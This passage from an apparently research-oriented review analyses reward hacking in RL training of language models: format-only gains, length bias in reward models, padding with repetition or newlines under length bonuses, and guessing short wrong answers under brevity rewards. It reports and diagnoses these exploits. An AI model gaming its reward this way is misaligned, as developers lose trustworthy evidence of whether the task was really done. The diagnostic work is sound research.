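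One of the failed rewards in the GSM8K search shows how this kind of penalty can backfire. To stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning, it subtracted a point if the right answer appeared anywhere in the thinking block and added a point otherwise. The policy learned to keep the correct number out of its reasoning and then guess, and accuracy fell to 5.5%. Tarek and Beheshti's penalty is milder because it targets stock phrases rather than the answer itself, but it also gives the policy an incentive to leave something out of its reasoning.

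### Learning where to put the answer

A policy can also earn more from V by making its answers easier to find. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this alone can achieve. They trained models on maths problems with GRPO under two rewards. One was an ordinary 0/1 correctness reward, and the other was a format-only reward that used a symbolic maths library to check whether the answer was well-formed mathematics, but not whether it was correct.

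For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracy curves of the correctness and format-only runs were nearly the same for about the first 15 steps, when about 85% of the total improvement occurred. After that, the correctness run kept improving slowly, while the format-only run stayed almost flat, even after 100 steps.

How close the format-only run came by the end depended heavily on the model. The scores below are averages over three maths benchmarks, and the last column is the format-only gain divided by the correctness gain:

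| Model | Before | Correctness reward | Format-only reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Llama 3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

Small differences in the average mean little, because a single problem on AIME 2024, which has only 30, moves it by about 1.1 points. The gaps for Llama and Mathstral are too large to dismiss on those grounds.

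A rise in V during the first steps is poor evidence that the model is learning from the reference answers, because a reward containing no information about the answers produced the same rise in the Qwen model. A developer can measure what the verifier contributed by how far the correctness run outperforms a format-only run on the same model. An early rise that a developer can't credit to the verifier is still not an exploit, because the additional accepted answers are correct.

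The 85% figure describes when the gains came, not how much of the gain formatting caused. Xin and colleagues measured format and answer accuracy separately for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correctness training raised format accuracy from 87.3% to 95.0%, although the reward had no format term, and raised answer accuracy from 61.7% to 74.0%. Assuming every correct answer was also well formatted, accuracy among well-formatted responses rose from 71% to 78%. If it had stayed at 71%, better formatting would have added 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained in answer accuracy. The same calculation for the format-only run gives 6.4 of 8.4 points. On this benchmark, then, formatting explains most of the format-only gain but less than half of the gain from correctness training.

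Xin and colleagues argue more broadly that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Their evidence is pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts is right. On MATH500 it was 94.0% before training, 94.0% after format-only training and 94.4% after correctness training. On AIME 2024 it was 63.3%, 66.7% and 73.3%, a difference of at most three problems. These results fit their argument, but a model with a high pass@64 could score low on a single attempt for two reasons. It may often write the right answer where the parser can't find it, or it may reach the right answer only some of the time. Format learning in the strict sense covers only the first, and rescoring the original model's responses with a more lenient parser would show how common it was.

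Format learning can also cause a false alarm in an audit. In a hypothetical example, a model's answers are right 55% of the time throughout training. At first the verifier accepts only 40% of its responses because the parser misses some right answers, but by the end it accepts every right answer. Reward rises by 15 points with no change in true correctness, which looks just like an exploit. Wahi's amplified gap is +0.15, although the verifier never accepted a wrong answer. An auditor can avoid the false alarm by counting accepted wrong answers and rejected right answers separately.

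### Right answers in the wrong place

Sometimes the policy never fully learns the format, so a strict parser keeps rejecting correct answers. Ahmadi and colleagues tested for this after combining several of their extra rewards in one training run. They scored the responses first with a strict parser, which accepted only a number inside solution tags, and then with a flexible parser, which searched the whole response for a number if the strict one failed.

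For the five mixes with five to ten extra rewards and a full training run, flexible parsing raised accuracy by 0.012 to 0.020. For the mix with three extra rewards it raised accuracy by 0.092. The published recall figures make it possible to work out why:

| Mix | Strict accuracy | No readable answer | Accuracy among readable answers | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five extra rewards (best mix) | 0.660 | 0.080 | 0.717 | 0.673 |
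| Three extra rewards | 0.585 | 0.186 | 0.718 | 0.677 |

The two models were equally accurate on responses the strict parser could read, so the 7.5-point difference in strict accuracy came entirely from e. The flexible parser recovered a correct answer from about half of the three-reward model's unreadable responses, compared with about 15% of the other model's. The two extra rewards had made the model better at using the tags, but a developer who relied on the strict score would have concluded that they had improved its arithmetic.

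The choice of metric hid this during the search. The researchers ranked rewards by F1, a score that combines precision and recall, because they wanted to balance correct answers against format compliance. But they counted every question as right, wrong or missing, and with those definitions F1 depends only on strict accuracy A:

$$F_1 = \frac{2A}{1+A}.$$

It therefore ranks the runs as strict accuracy does, and a missing answer is penalized the same as a wrong one. The headline comparison has the same problem. Strict accuracy was 0.438 with the base rewards alone and 0.660 with the best mix, but the paper gives no flexible score for the base-rewards run, so some of the 22-point gain may come from better tags.

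### A score of zero on easy problems

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that is harder to classify. The paper proposes a system that picks or writes a suitable reward function for each prompt. For comparison, the researchers trained three policies from Qwen3-8B on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat, each with a different learned reward model that scored all the tasks. All three policies scored 0.00 on GSM8K, where the original model had scored 31.99, but on the much harder Hendrycks-MATH their scores rose from 19.80 to 35.80, 67.00 and 72.60.

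A model that solves 72.6% of competition problems can still do grade-school arithmetic. The instructions asked for four hash marks before a GSM8K answer and a box around a Hendrycks-MATH answer, but when the researchers inspected the responses, they found that the policies boxed their answers for both datasets. Feng and colleagues call this format hacking and say that it lets the policy exploit the reward system.

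It is doubtful that the policy exploited any reward term. The only format rule described for these runs set the reward to zero if the reasoning was not inside thinking tags. It did not cover how to present the answer, so there was no format bonus for boxing it. The only other possible source of a reward for boxing is the learned reward model. If it scored boxed GSM8K answers above identical answers after hash marks, the policy was exploiting a flaw in V. If it scored them the same, the policy gained nothing by switching, and the habit probably spread from one dataset to the other because nothing in the reward discouraged it. The published results fit both explanations. To decide between them, someone could take a few hundred GSM8K solutions, change only the format of the last line, and compare the reward model's scores.

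In either case, V did not measure whether the response followed an explicit instruction, much like the constraint checker in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. The zero came from the evaluation's strict parser, which these runs never used as a reward. When Feng and colleagues trained the same model with a rule-based check of the final number, it scored 95.30 on GSM8K. Removing a format bonus would do nothing here, and the reward instead needs the answer-format requirement it lacked.

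The explanation may not extend to their other model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its GSM8K score also fell with the same three reward models, from 60.50 to between 1.21 and 16.15. But it fell to 42.38 with the rule-based check too, and a reward model's insensitivity to answer format can't explain that drop.

### Signs that separate them

A developer can distinguish the three situations by logging e and a separately, scoring saved responses with both a strict and a flexible parser, and reading some of the text between the tags. The typical patterns are:

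| Measurement | Bonus without reasoning | Learning the format | Parser missing right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of readable answers (e) | high | rising | low or falling |
| Accuracy among readable answers (a) | flat or falling | roughly flat | roughly flat |
| Flexible minus strict accuracy | near zero | shrinking | large, and staying large |
| Text between the tags | empty, generic or unrelated to the answer | little changed | little changed |

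The GSM8K policy with the brevity bonus fits the first pattern: 99.3% of its answers were readable, but almost all of them were wrong. Runs can also mix the patterns. Correctness training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised both e and a, so a developer would need to split the gain between them, as in the MATH500 calculation above.

The flexible parser can also mark wrong answers as correct. A search for any number in the response can match an intermediate result that happens to equal the answer, and on multiple-choice questions a search for the letter A will find one in almost any English text. The parser's score therefore does not measure true correctness. The responses on which the two parsers disagree are worth reading by hand, since each is either a right answer that the strict parser missed or an accidental match by the flexible one.

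## Why outputs grow longer

Longer responses are among the easiest changes to spot in a training log, but they have at least five possible causes. A learned reward model may prefer long answers. The reward may include a length bonus. A correctness metric may give higher scores to answers that contain more. The loss function may penalise long wrong answers more weakly than short ones, even if no reward term depends on length. Or the model may have learned to solve problems that need longer working.

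### A reward model that prefers length

Earlier RLHF papers had noticed that outputs grew longer and mostly dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt to find the cause in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, labelled by human annotators. Stack has answers to technical questions, with upvotes as labels. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both responses and was prompted to make one of them worse.

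Their main measurement compares responses of similar length. They sorted responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and computed Δ_b, the rise in average reward within bucket b. If n_b is the number of responses in the bucket, counting both models, the non-length reward gain is

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\Delta_b}{\sum_b n_b}.$$

The rest of the rise in reward comes from responses moving into longer buckets, where scores were already higher.

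| Dataset | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

(The published shares differ slightly from the ratios of the rounded gains.)

On WebGPT, nearly all of the extra reward came from longer responses. Such estimates are less reliable on WebGPT and Stack, because few length buckets contained responses from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with three times the KL weight, which kept WebGPT responses to 120 tokens. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. The share it did not explain was 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its responses were already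 close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

These figures settle the accounting, but they don't show that the reward model is at fault, since a longer answer to a general question may also be more informative. The researchers next trained policies on a reward that ignored content altogether:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{T} - 1\right|,$$

where T is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models standing in for human annotators then compared each policy's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. They preferred the length-only policy in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, and the policy trained with the learned reward model in 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, the learned reward models were hardly more useful than a token count.

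To test whether the judges simply preferred longer answers, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, more than the length-only policy's 118, but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length had evidently changed something besides length. The KL term seems to matter, because without it the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The researchers suggest that the term discourages repetitive padding, so the policy fills the space with more descriptive writing. A better win rate is therefore weak evidence that a reward model measures quality, since a reward with no information about quality produced nearly the same improvement.

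To isolate the cause of the growth, parts of the pipeline were changed one at a time. The PPO stage was tested with a heavier KL penalty, a length penalty, long responses left out of the updates, and a rescaled reward. These changes often slowed the growth, but in every run that learned at all, responses still ended up longer than before training. The share of the reward gain due to length stayed similar.

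That pointed to the reward models, which tended to score longer responses higher. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference labels favoured length much less. Always choosing the longer response would have matched them in only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. Singhal and colleagues traced the difference to how the reward models learned. The models never became confident on most training pairs, and where they did, they mostly favoured the longer response, even when the shorter one was labelled as better.

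The clearest causal evidence comes from Stack, where changing the reward model's data reversed the growth. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference, then retrained the reward model. Its correlation with length fell to −0.09. The policy trained with it averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and the judges preferred its answers to those of standard PPO in 57% of comparisons.

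The other datasets give less support. Balancing the WebGPT data cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On the same dataset, adding answers to unrelated questions as negative examples halved the correlation and shortened the policy's responses from 230 to 139 tokens, with almost no loss in preference. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, and neither change brought responses back to their original length. The reward model is probably the main source there too, but that conclusion rests more on the failure of the PPO changes than on successful fixes to the reward model.

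### Taking length out of the reward model

*ODIN* (2024) attempts a repair inside the reward model. It gives the model two output heads, a quality head r_Q and a length head r_ℓ, which share the same underlying features. During training, the sum of the two heads should rank the preferred response first. An additional loss is

$$|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_\ell,\ell),$$

where ℓ is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation. Minimising it pushes the length head towards a perfect correlation with length and the quality head towards none. Another loss keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal. The developers then discard the length head and use only r_Q as the reward.

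GPT-4 rated policies trained on r_Q higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens upwards, even though the ordinary reward model was used with reward clipping, length penalties and more tuning. Eight college students also preferred the r_Q policies when they compared responses of similar length. These results support Singhal and colleagues' diagnosis, because changing the reward model helped more than adjusting the reinforcement learning.

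The correlation between the score from ODIN's quality head and length was −0.03 on the test data, but some preference for length remained. When people had preferred the longer of two responses, ODIN's accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary reward model. When they had preferred the shorter one, ODIN's accuracy was higher, at 45.4% compared with 39.3%, but still below chance. People had preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%.

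The correlation can be near zero despite this remaining preference because it pools responses to many prompts, whereas the two responses in a pair answer the same one. GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so a developer checking a reward model for length bias should compute the correlation within each prompt's group, as Singhal and colleagues did.

Later work confirms the bias in newer models. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that ODIN wrongly assumes a linear relation between length and reward. They trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, and alternated this with training the reward model so that its rewards were uncorrelated with the prediction. In reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, the reward rose almost linearly with length for short responses, then flattened, and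 in some cases fell slightly for the longest.

Once a reward model's scores stop rising with length, any further growth in output length probably has another cause. Zhao and colleagues tested their correction for length bias by using the reward model to pick the best of eight responses and to relabel preference pairs. They did not test it with PPO or GRPO, so their evidence on the shape of the bias is more relevant here than their evidence on the correction.

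### A bonus for length

Developers of reasoning models sometimes reward length on purpose, because longer reasoning leaves room to check and correct mistakes. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed a "cosine reward" that depends on both correctness and length. A right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Shorter right answers get higher rewards, and longer wrong answers get smaller penalties. They included the last rule to encourage the model to think longer when it was unlikely to succeed.

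With enough training, the policy exploited that rule. It lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating text, and it less often used the word "alternatively", which the researchers counted as a sign of trying a new approach. After they added a penalty on repeated word sequences, applied to the repeated tokens themselves, the model gave shorter responses and scored better on benchmarks. They also noticed that the pressure to lengthen was strongest when training accuracy was low, which fits the design, since the reward favours length only in wrong answers.

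The success of the repetition penalty doesn't prove that the cosine reward caused the repetition, because such a penalty would suppress repetition from any source. Yeo and colleagues got better evidence from separate runs in which they tested the incentive directly by varying the reward's settings. Responses grew longer when they lowered the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones, and grew explosively when they let the reward for right answers increase with length.

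Length rewards can also produce filler that doesn't look like reasoning. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts. One reward term gave 1 point for any response between 150 and 400 tokens long, whether or not the answer was right. Early in training, some policies padded their responses with newline characters or repeated redundant steps, and without intervention, training could collapse beyond recovery.

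Sinha and colleagues made the length reward more gradual, giving half a point from 100 tokens and the full point only above 150. They also set it to zero for any response with more than five newlines in a row. They describe these changes as mitigations but report no run that tests them separately. The newline rule addresses only one kind of filler and would not catch repeated reasoning steps. The more gradual reward may reduce both kinds by easing the pressure to lengthen suddenly.

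Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tested a simpler bonus:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{\mathrm{len}_{max}} + C,$$

where len_max is the size of the context window, the most text the model can handle at once, and C is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Right answers always outscore wrong ones, but as in the invented run, length can still outweigh a better chance of being right. Extending a response from a quarter of the window to three quarters adds 0.5 to the reward, as much as a 25-point rise in that chance.

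Accuracy fell as responses grew longer. The researchers read samples and found that more responses were reaching the end of the window before giving an answer. A developer can distinguish this from worse reasoning by logging the share of responses that finish and the accuracy among those that do. If only the share that finish falls, the model is running out of room. If accuracy among finished responses falls too, the extra text may be replacing useful work, although accuracy can also fall because the set of problems on which responses finish has changed.

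In the same experiments, the selection of training data also created an incentive for length. Chen and colleagues trained one run only on questions whose right answers were longer, on average, than the wrong ones. In another run, they chose pairs of responses in which the right one was longer. Outputs grew longer in both runs, even though the reward had no length bonus, because the selection had made length a predictor of success. An investigation of length growth therefore needs to cover the rules for filtering prompts and responses as well as the reward function.

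One of their alternatives rewarded words such as "wait" and "verify", up to a limit of 20, instead of length. Responses still became longer, but performance did not suffer noticeably as it did in the other runs. This suggests that a capped bonus is safer, or that these words accompany useful reasoning, or both. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### A correctness metric that pays for more

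If an answer can contain several items, a policy may add more of them to raise V, as with the lists of emotion words described earlier. *AffectGPT-RL* reports that the model scored 68.39 without a length penalty, when it produced those overlong lists. With three penalties that each prevented the lists, the model scored 68.05, 67.79 and 67.60, from the loosest penalty to the strictest.

The long lists had therefore raised the benchmark score by less than one point, so a developer looking for a large jump in V would have missed them. Such a small gain can still affect the policy because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the gain in groups with similar scores.

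A length penalty treats the symptom here. One of the three penalties multiplies the accuracy reward by

$$\min\left(1,\frac{n_{ref}}{n}\right),$$

where n is the number of words in the answer and n_ref the number in the reference. It costs nothing to add words until the answer has as many as the reference, and the metric still ignores synonyms. The policy can therefore go on adding redundant words whenever its list is short. The penalty also requires a reference list of about the right length. Charging for redundant words within the metric would deal with the cause, while the penalty only limits how far the policy can exploit it.

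Ranked lists of medical diagnoses seem open to the same exploit. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) scored lists in two ways. Accuracy depends on whether the right answer appears anywhere in the list. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position. Neither score falls when a model adds items at the end, so both encourage an unsure model to keep adding them.

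But the longest lists in the study did not come from reinforcement learning on these scores:

| Model | Training or prompt | Mean items per list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | asked for a list | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | asked to reason first, then list | 185.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | asked for a list | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | imitated multiple-choice answers | 141.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | accuracy of the list | 5.9 |
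| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | reciprocal rank | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | reciprocal rank, with a language-model judge | 4.5 |

Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model began with varied diagnoses and then repeated itself. They suggest that its training had included too few lists for it to learn when to stop. No reward caused this failure to end the response.

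The 17-item lists are a better candidate for an exploit, because that policy did train on ranked lists. A language model graded its accuracy at 61.6%, compared with 60.9% for the policy that averaged 4.5 items, so the extra items added very little accuracy. The average is also a poor guide to typical behaviour, since a few runaway lists can raise it substantially. The median length and the share of repeated items would show whether the policy had learned to add guesses or sometimes failed to stop. Before blaming a metric for long lists, a developer also needs the list length from the same prompt before training. All three reinforcement learning runs appear to have lengthened the lists relative to the first row of the table, but to have shortened them drastically relative to the second.

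### A bias in the loss function

GRPO can favour longer wrong answers when the reward is only a 0/1 verdict. In the objective as Sinha and colleagues write it out, training first averages over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group. Just after sampling, clipping has no effect. Leaving out the KL term, the update then follows

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

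where |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. If training summed over the tokens instead of averaging, each response would have a weight of A_i. Dividing by length makes the update behave as if the reward for response i were A_i/|y_i|.

In the earlier group of sixteen, each of the twelve rejected responses had an advantage of about −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.0058 in a rejected response of 100 tokens and −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training discourages both responses, but it discourages each token of the shorter one ten times as strongly.

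Suppose six of the twelve rejected responses are short and six are long, with an average weight of −0.0032. The update then has one part that discourages all twelve equally and another, the length bias, that shifts probability from the short ones to the long ones. The length bias would be zero if training divided by a fixed number, such as the maximum length, instead of by each response's own length, because every rejected response would then have the same weight.

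Among accepted responses, the bias instead reinforces short ones more than long ones. Each has an advantage of about +1.73, so its per-token weight is +0.0173 at 100 tokens and +0.00173 at 1,000. The derivation predicts pressure on wrong answers to lengthen and on right answers to shorten. It doesn't predict whether average length will rise or fall, because the positive and negative advantages in a group sum to zero.

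When the verifier accepts no response in a group, the length bias appears only if another term, such as the format term, gives the responses different rewards. Among wrong answers without the required tags, the longer ones then receive a smaller penalty per token.

This cause is easy to miss because removing reward terms one at a time would not reveal it. The direct test is to repeat the run with the same reward but a fixed divisor, to see whether wrong answers still grow longer. The algebra gives the direction of the pressure on length but not its size, which also depends on the optimiser, clipping and how widely response lengths vary.

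A gap between the lengths of right and wrong answers is not enough to identify the bias. Chen and colleagues measured such gaps in several reasoning models before training them further. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 3,295 tokens in its right answers to 500 maths problems and 14,442 in its wrong ones. Hard problems would produce a gap like this under any loss function, because they take more working and models get them wrong more often. An increase in the length of wrong answers to the same problems during training is more informative.

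### Reasoning that needs the room

Outputs can also grow longer as a model's reasoning improves. Chen and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, without prior fine-tuning, on a reward for correctness and format, with no length bonus and no KL term. Responses started at about 500 tokens and grew steadily, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%. Words associated with checking and revising also became more common. They conclude that length is a consequence of better reasoning, not its cause, and cite the failure of their length bonus as support.

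Rising accuracy makes an exploit less likely, but the loss function could still be contributing to the growth in length. The model could be learning to use longer reasoning on some problems while its wrong answers to others also grow longer without any benefit. A curve of average length can't separate these effects. Plotting length separately for problems the model has newly learned to solve and problems it still fails would be more informative.

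Other runs show that accuracy can rise without longer output. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned another model on about 50,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning, so its answers were long from the start. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy kept improving while the length of its answers fluctuated and sometimes fell. Yeo and colleagues raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 maths problems from 52.0% to 77.4% without its responses ever becoming longer than before training.

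Length can also keep growing after it has stopped being useful. Before introducing the cosine reward, Yeo and colleagues trained two models that had learned long reasoning from examples. The only reward was 1 for a right answer, so no term rewarded length directly. Responses still lengthened until many exceeded the 16,000-token context window, and accuracy eventually dropped to near zero. The share of responses that exceeded the window levelled off below 100%. The researchers attribute this to the window acting as a length penalty, since a response that exceeds it gets no reward.

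They therefore introduced the cosine reward, which depends on length, partly to control growth that was already happening. Length and training accuracy became more stable with it, but it later led to the repetition on hard questions. A developer who removed the reward because of that repetition might have brought back the earlier problem.

The run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B contains another false sign of better reasoning. Its responses became shorter and then longer, while accuracy rose. In the second part of the run, length and accuracy therefore rose together, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the policy's divergence from the reference model fell. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was pulling the policy back towards the longer responses it had given before training. The timing fits this explanation, but they didn't test it by repeating the run without the penalty.

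## Length penalties and how weighting decides which term wins

A length term can penalize every token or give a bonus for staying under a limit. A policy can benefit from either by stopping early and guessing, without solving the problem. Developers set the weights so that a correct answer is worth more than a short one, but GRPO rescales the rewards within each rollout group, which can make the weights irrelevant.

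### Short wrong answers

A reward for correctness and length can be written as V + wL, where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 for a response under the token limit and 0 otherwise. A short wrong answer then earns w, and a right answer over the limit earns 1. When w = 1 these rewards are equal, so the policy gains nothing by solving a problem that needs more tokens than the limit allows.

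The same thing can happen when wrong answers receive only penalties. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, describe the length score used for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model. For a right answer of ℓ tokens it is

$$0.5 - \frac{\ell-\ell_{min}}{\ell_{max}-\ell_{min}},$$

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A wrong answer gets the same score, but never more than zero. The shortest wrong answer therefore loses nothing and the longest loses 0.5. Under GRPO, escaping a penalty that others in the group receive is as good as earning a bonus. When Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried this score, training collapsed. They blame the payment for brevity regardless of correctness, but they omit the results, so the claim is hard to check.

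The obvious repair is a conditioned reward, which pays for brevity only when the verifier accepts the answer. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, compared the two versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, along with several weights for the conditioned version. Before training, the model averaged 58.9% accuracy and 4,765 tokens over five maths benchmarks. After 100 training steps the averages were:

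| Answers that earn the length reward | Length weight ÷ correctness weight | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| right only | 0.67 | 62.4% | 4,547 |
| right only | 0.90 | 61.8% | 3,243 |
| right only | 1.11 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| right only | 1.50 | 60.3% | 4,482 |
| all | 1.11 | 60.2% | 4,658 |

At the same weights, rewarding brevity in all answers gave lower accuracy than rewarding it only in correct ones, as expected, but it also gave much longer outputs. Han and colleagues suggest that short wrong answers and long correct ones earned similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers. This would explain why the outputs stayed close to their original length.

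The rest of the table makes the comparison less convincing. Two of the runs that gave the length reward only to right answers also ended at about 4,500 tokens, and raising the length weight from 1.11 to 1.50 times the correctness weight made outputs longer. Han and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in scale, with a 0/1 correctness reward outweighing a length reward of smaller range. But by their own formula, the length reward runs from 0.05 for the longest right answer to 1.19 for the shortest, which is not a smaller range. Variation between single runs could explain these erratic results, as well as the difference between giving the length reward to all answers and giving it only to right ones.

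### Less accuracy, more reward

A conditioned reward can still favour responses that are right less often. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report such a case in one of the methods they used for comparison, called Efficient Reasoning. Their basic reward was 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format. Efficient Reasoning then subtracts

$$\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\bar\ell}{s}\right)$$

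from the reward of each right answer, where ℓ̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers in the group, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the training problems fell at first, while the total reward rose. The researchers call this reward hacking and say that it mostly affects simple questions.

Wrong answers receive no length reward here, however short they are. The policy could still gain by accepting a lower chance of being right in return for a higher reward when it was. With α = 0.4, a right answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. If longer answers are right 90% of the time, shorter answers earn more as long as they are right more than 78% of the time. If longer answers are right only 30% of the time, shorter answers must be right more than 26% of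 the time. The policy can therefore lose more percentage points of accuracy on easy problems than on hard ones and still earn more.

The benchmark results for several values of α fit this only partly:

| α | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 83.9% | 5,042 | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| 0.4 | 74.6% | 1,069 | 25.0% | 4,747 |
| 0.2 | 78.1% | 1,135 | 28.1% | 5,628 |
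| 0.1 | 77.0% | 1,228 | 29.0% | 6,301 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 1,193 | 30.2% | 4,839 |

Accuracy did fall more on MATH500, the easier benchmark. But by the same arithmetic, at α = 0.05 accuracy should fall by at most 1.4 points on a problem that the longer method solves 90% of the time. MATH500 accuracy fell by 9.5 points, about as much as at α = 0.4. The reward weights explain neither the size of this drop nor why an eightfold change in α barely changed the length of the answers.

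### Outputs that shrink with no length term

Short outputs don't prove that a brevity term is responsible. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on questions about images. A rule checked answers to questions with a definite solution, and a learned reward model scored answers to open-ended ones. With no length term in the reward, responses shortened steadily while the accuracy reward rose. The researchers call this reward hacking through brevity and say the short responses were often incomplete and frequently wrong.

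Their repair penalises a wrong answer if it is shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group. The penalty, which is capped, stabilised response length. Averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, scores rose on two maths benchmarks, from 41.88 to 44.52 and from 67.40 to 68.00, but fell on the other three benchmarks. The mean of all five was 43.06 without the penalty and 43.05 with it. The shorter responses evidently did not reduce the model's overall accuracy, so it is doubtful that they were an exploit.

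The reward included no length penalty, and the cause of the shortening remains open. Much of the training data consisted of multiple-choice questions and sums with a single numerical answer, and the model may have learned that it could answer many of them with less working. The learned reward model is a less likely cause, because Gulhane and Indurthi observed that it favoured verbose explanations.

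### Which term drives the update

The influence that a term gains by varying within a group can be calculated exactly. Write the total reward as R = Σ w_k r_k, where r_k is the score on term k. The variance of a sum is the sum of each part's covariance with the total, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(w_k r_k,\,R).$$

Dividing by Var(R) gives each term's share of the variance in the group:

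$$s_k=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_k r_k,\,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},\qquad \sum_k s_k=1.$$

The same shares apply to the advantages. GRPO scales the advantages in each group so that their mean square is 1, and term k contributes s_k of that mean square.

An invented group of four responses, with the weights of the earlier example (1 for V, 0.2 for F and 0.3 for L), shows how little the average scores reveal:

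| Response | V | F | L | R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long, right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | +0.63 |
| short, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +1.31 |
| short, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.97 |
| short, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.97 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.925 | 0 |
| Share of variance | 111% | 0% | −11% | 100% | |

F has the highest mean but no influence because it is saturated. L has a higher mean than V but a negative share, because the short responses in this group are mostly wrong and rewarding brevity therefore works against the total reward's ranking of the responses.

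A developer can log these shares from the scores on each term, without an audit. The shares describe a single moment in training, unlike the accounts of the invented run. They measure the signal from each term rather than the change it causes in the policy, because parameters affect many responses at once.

A group of four responses shows how rescaling changes the effect of the weights. One long response is right and three short ones are wrong, so the verifier rewards are V = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the length rewards are L = (0, 1, 1, 1). If both terms have a weight of 1, every total is 1 and all the advantages are zero, so the right answer has no effect on training. If the length weight is 0.9, the totals are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Dividing by their small standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73, the same as with no length term. At a length weight of 1.1, its advantage is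 −1.73. In this group, the advantages depend only on whether the length weight is below, equal to or above 1.

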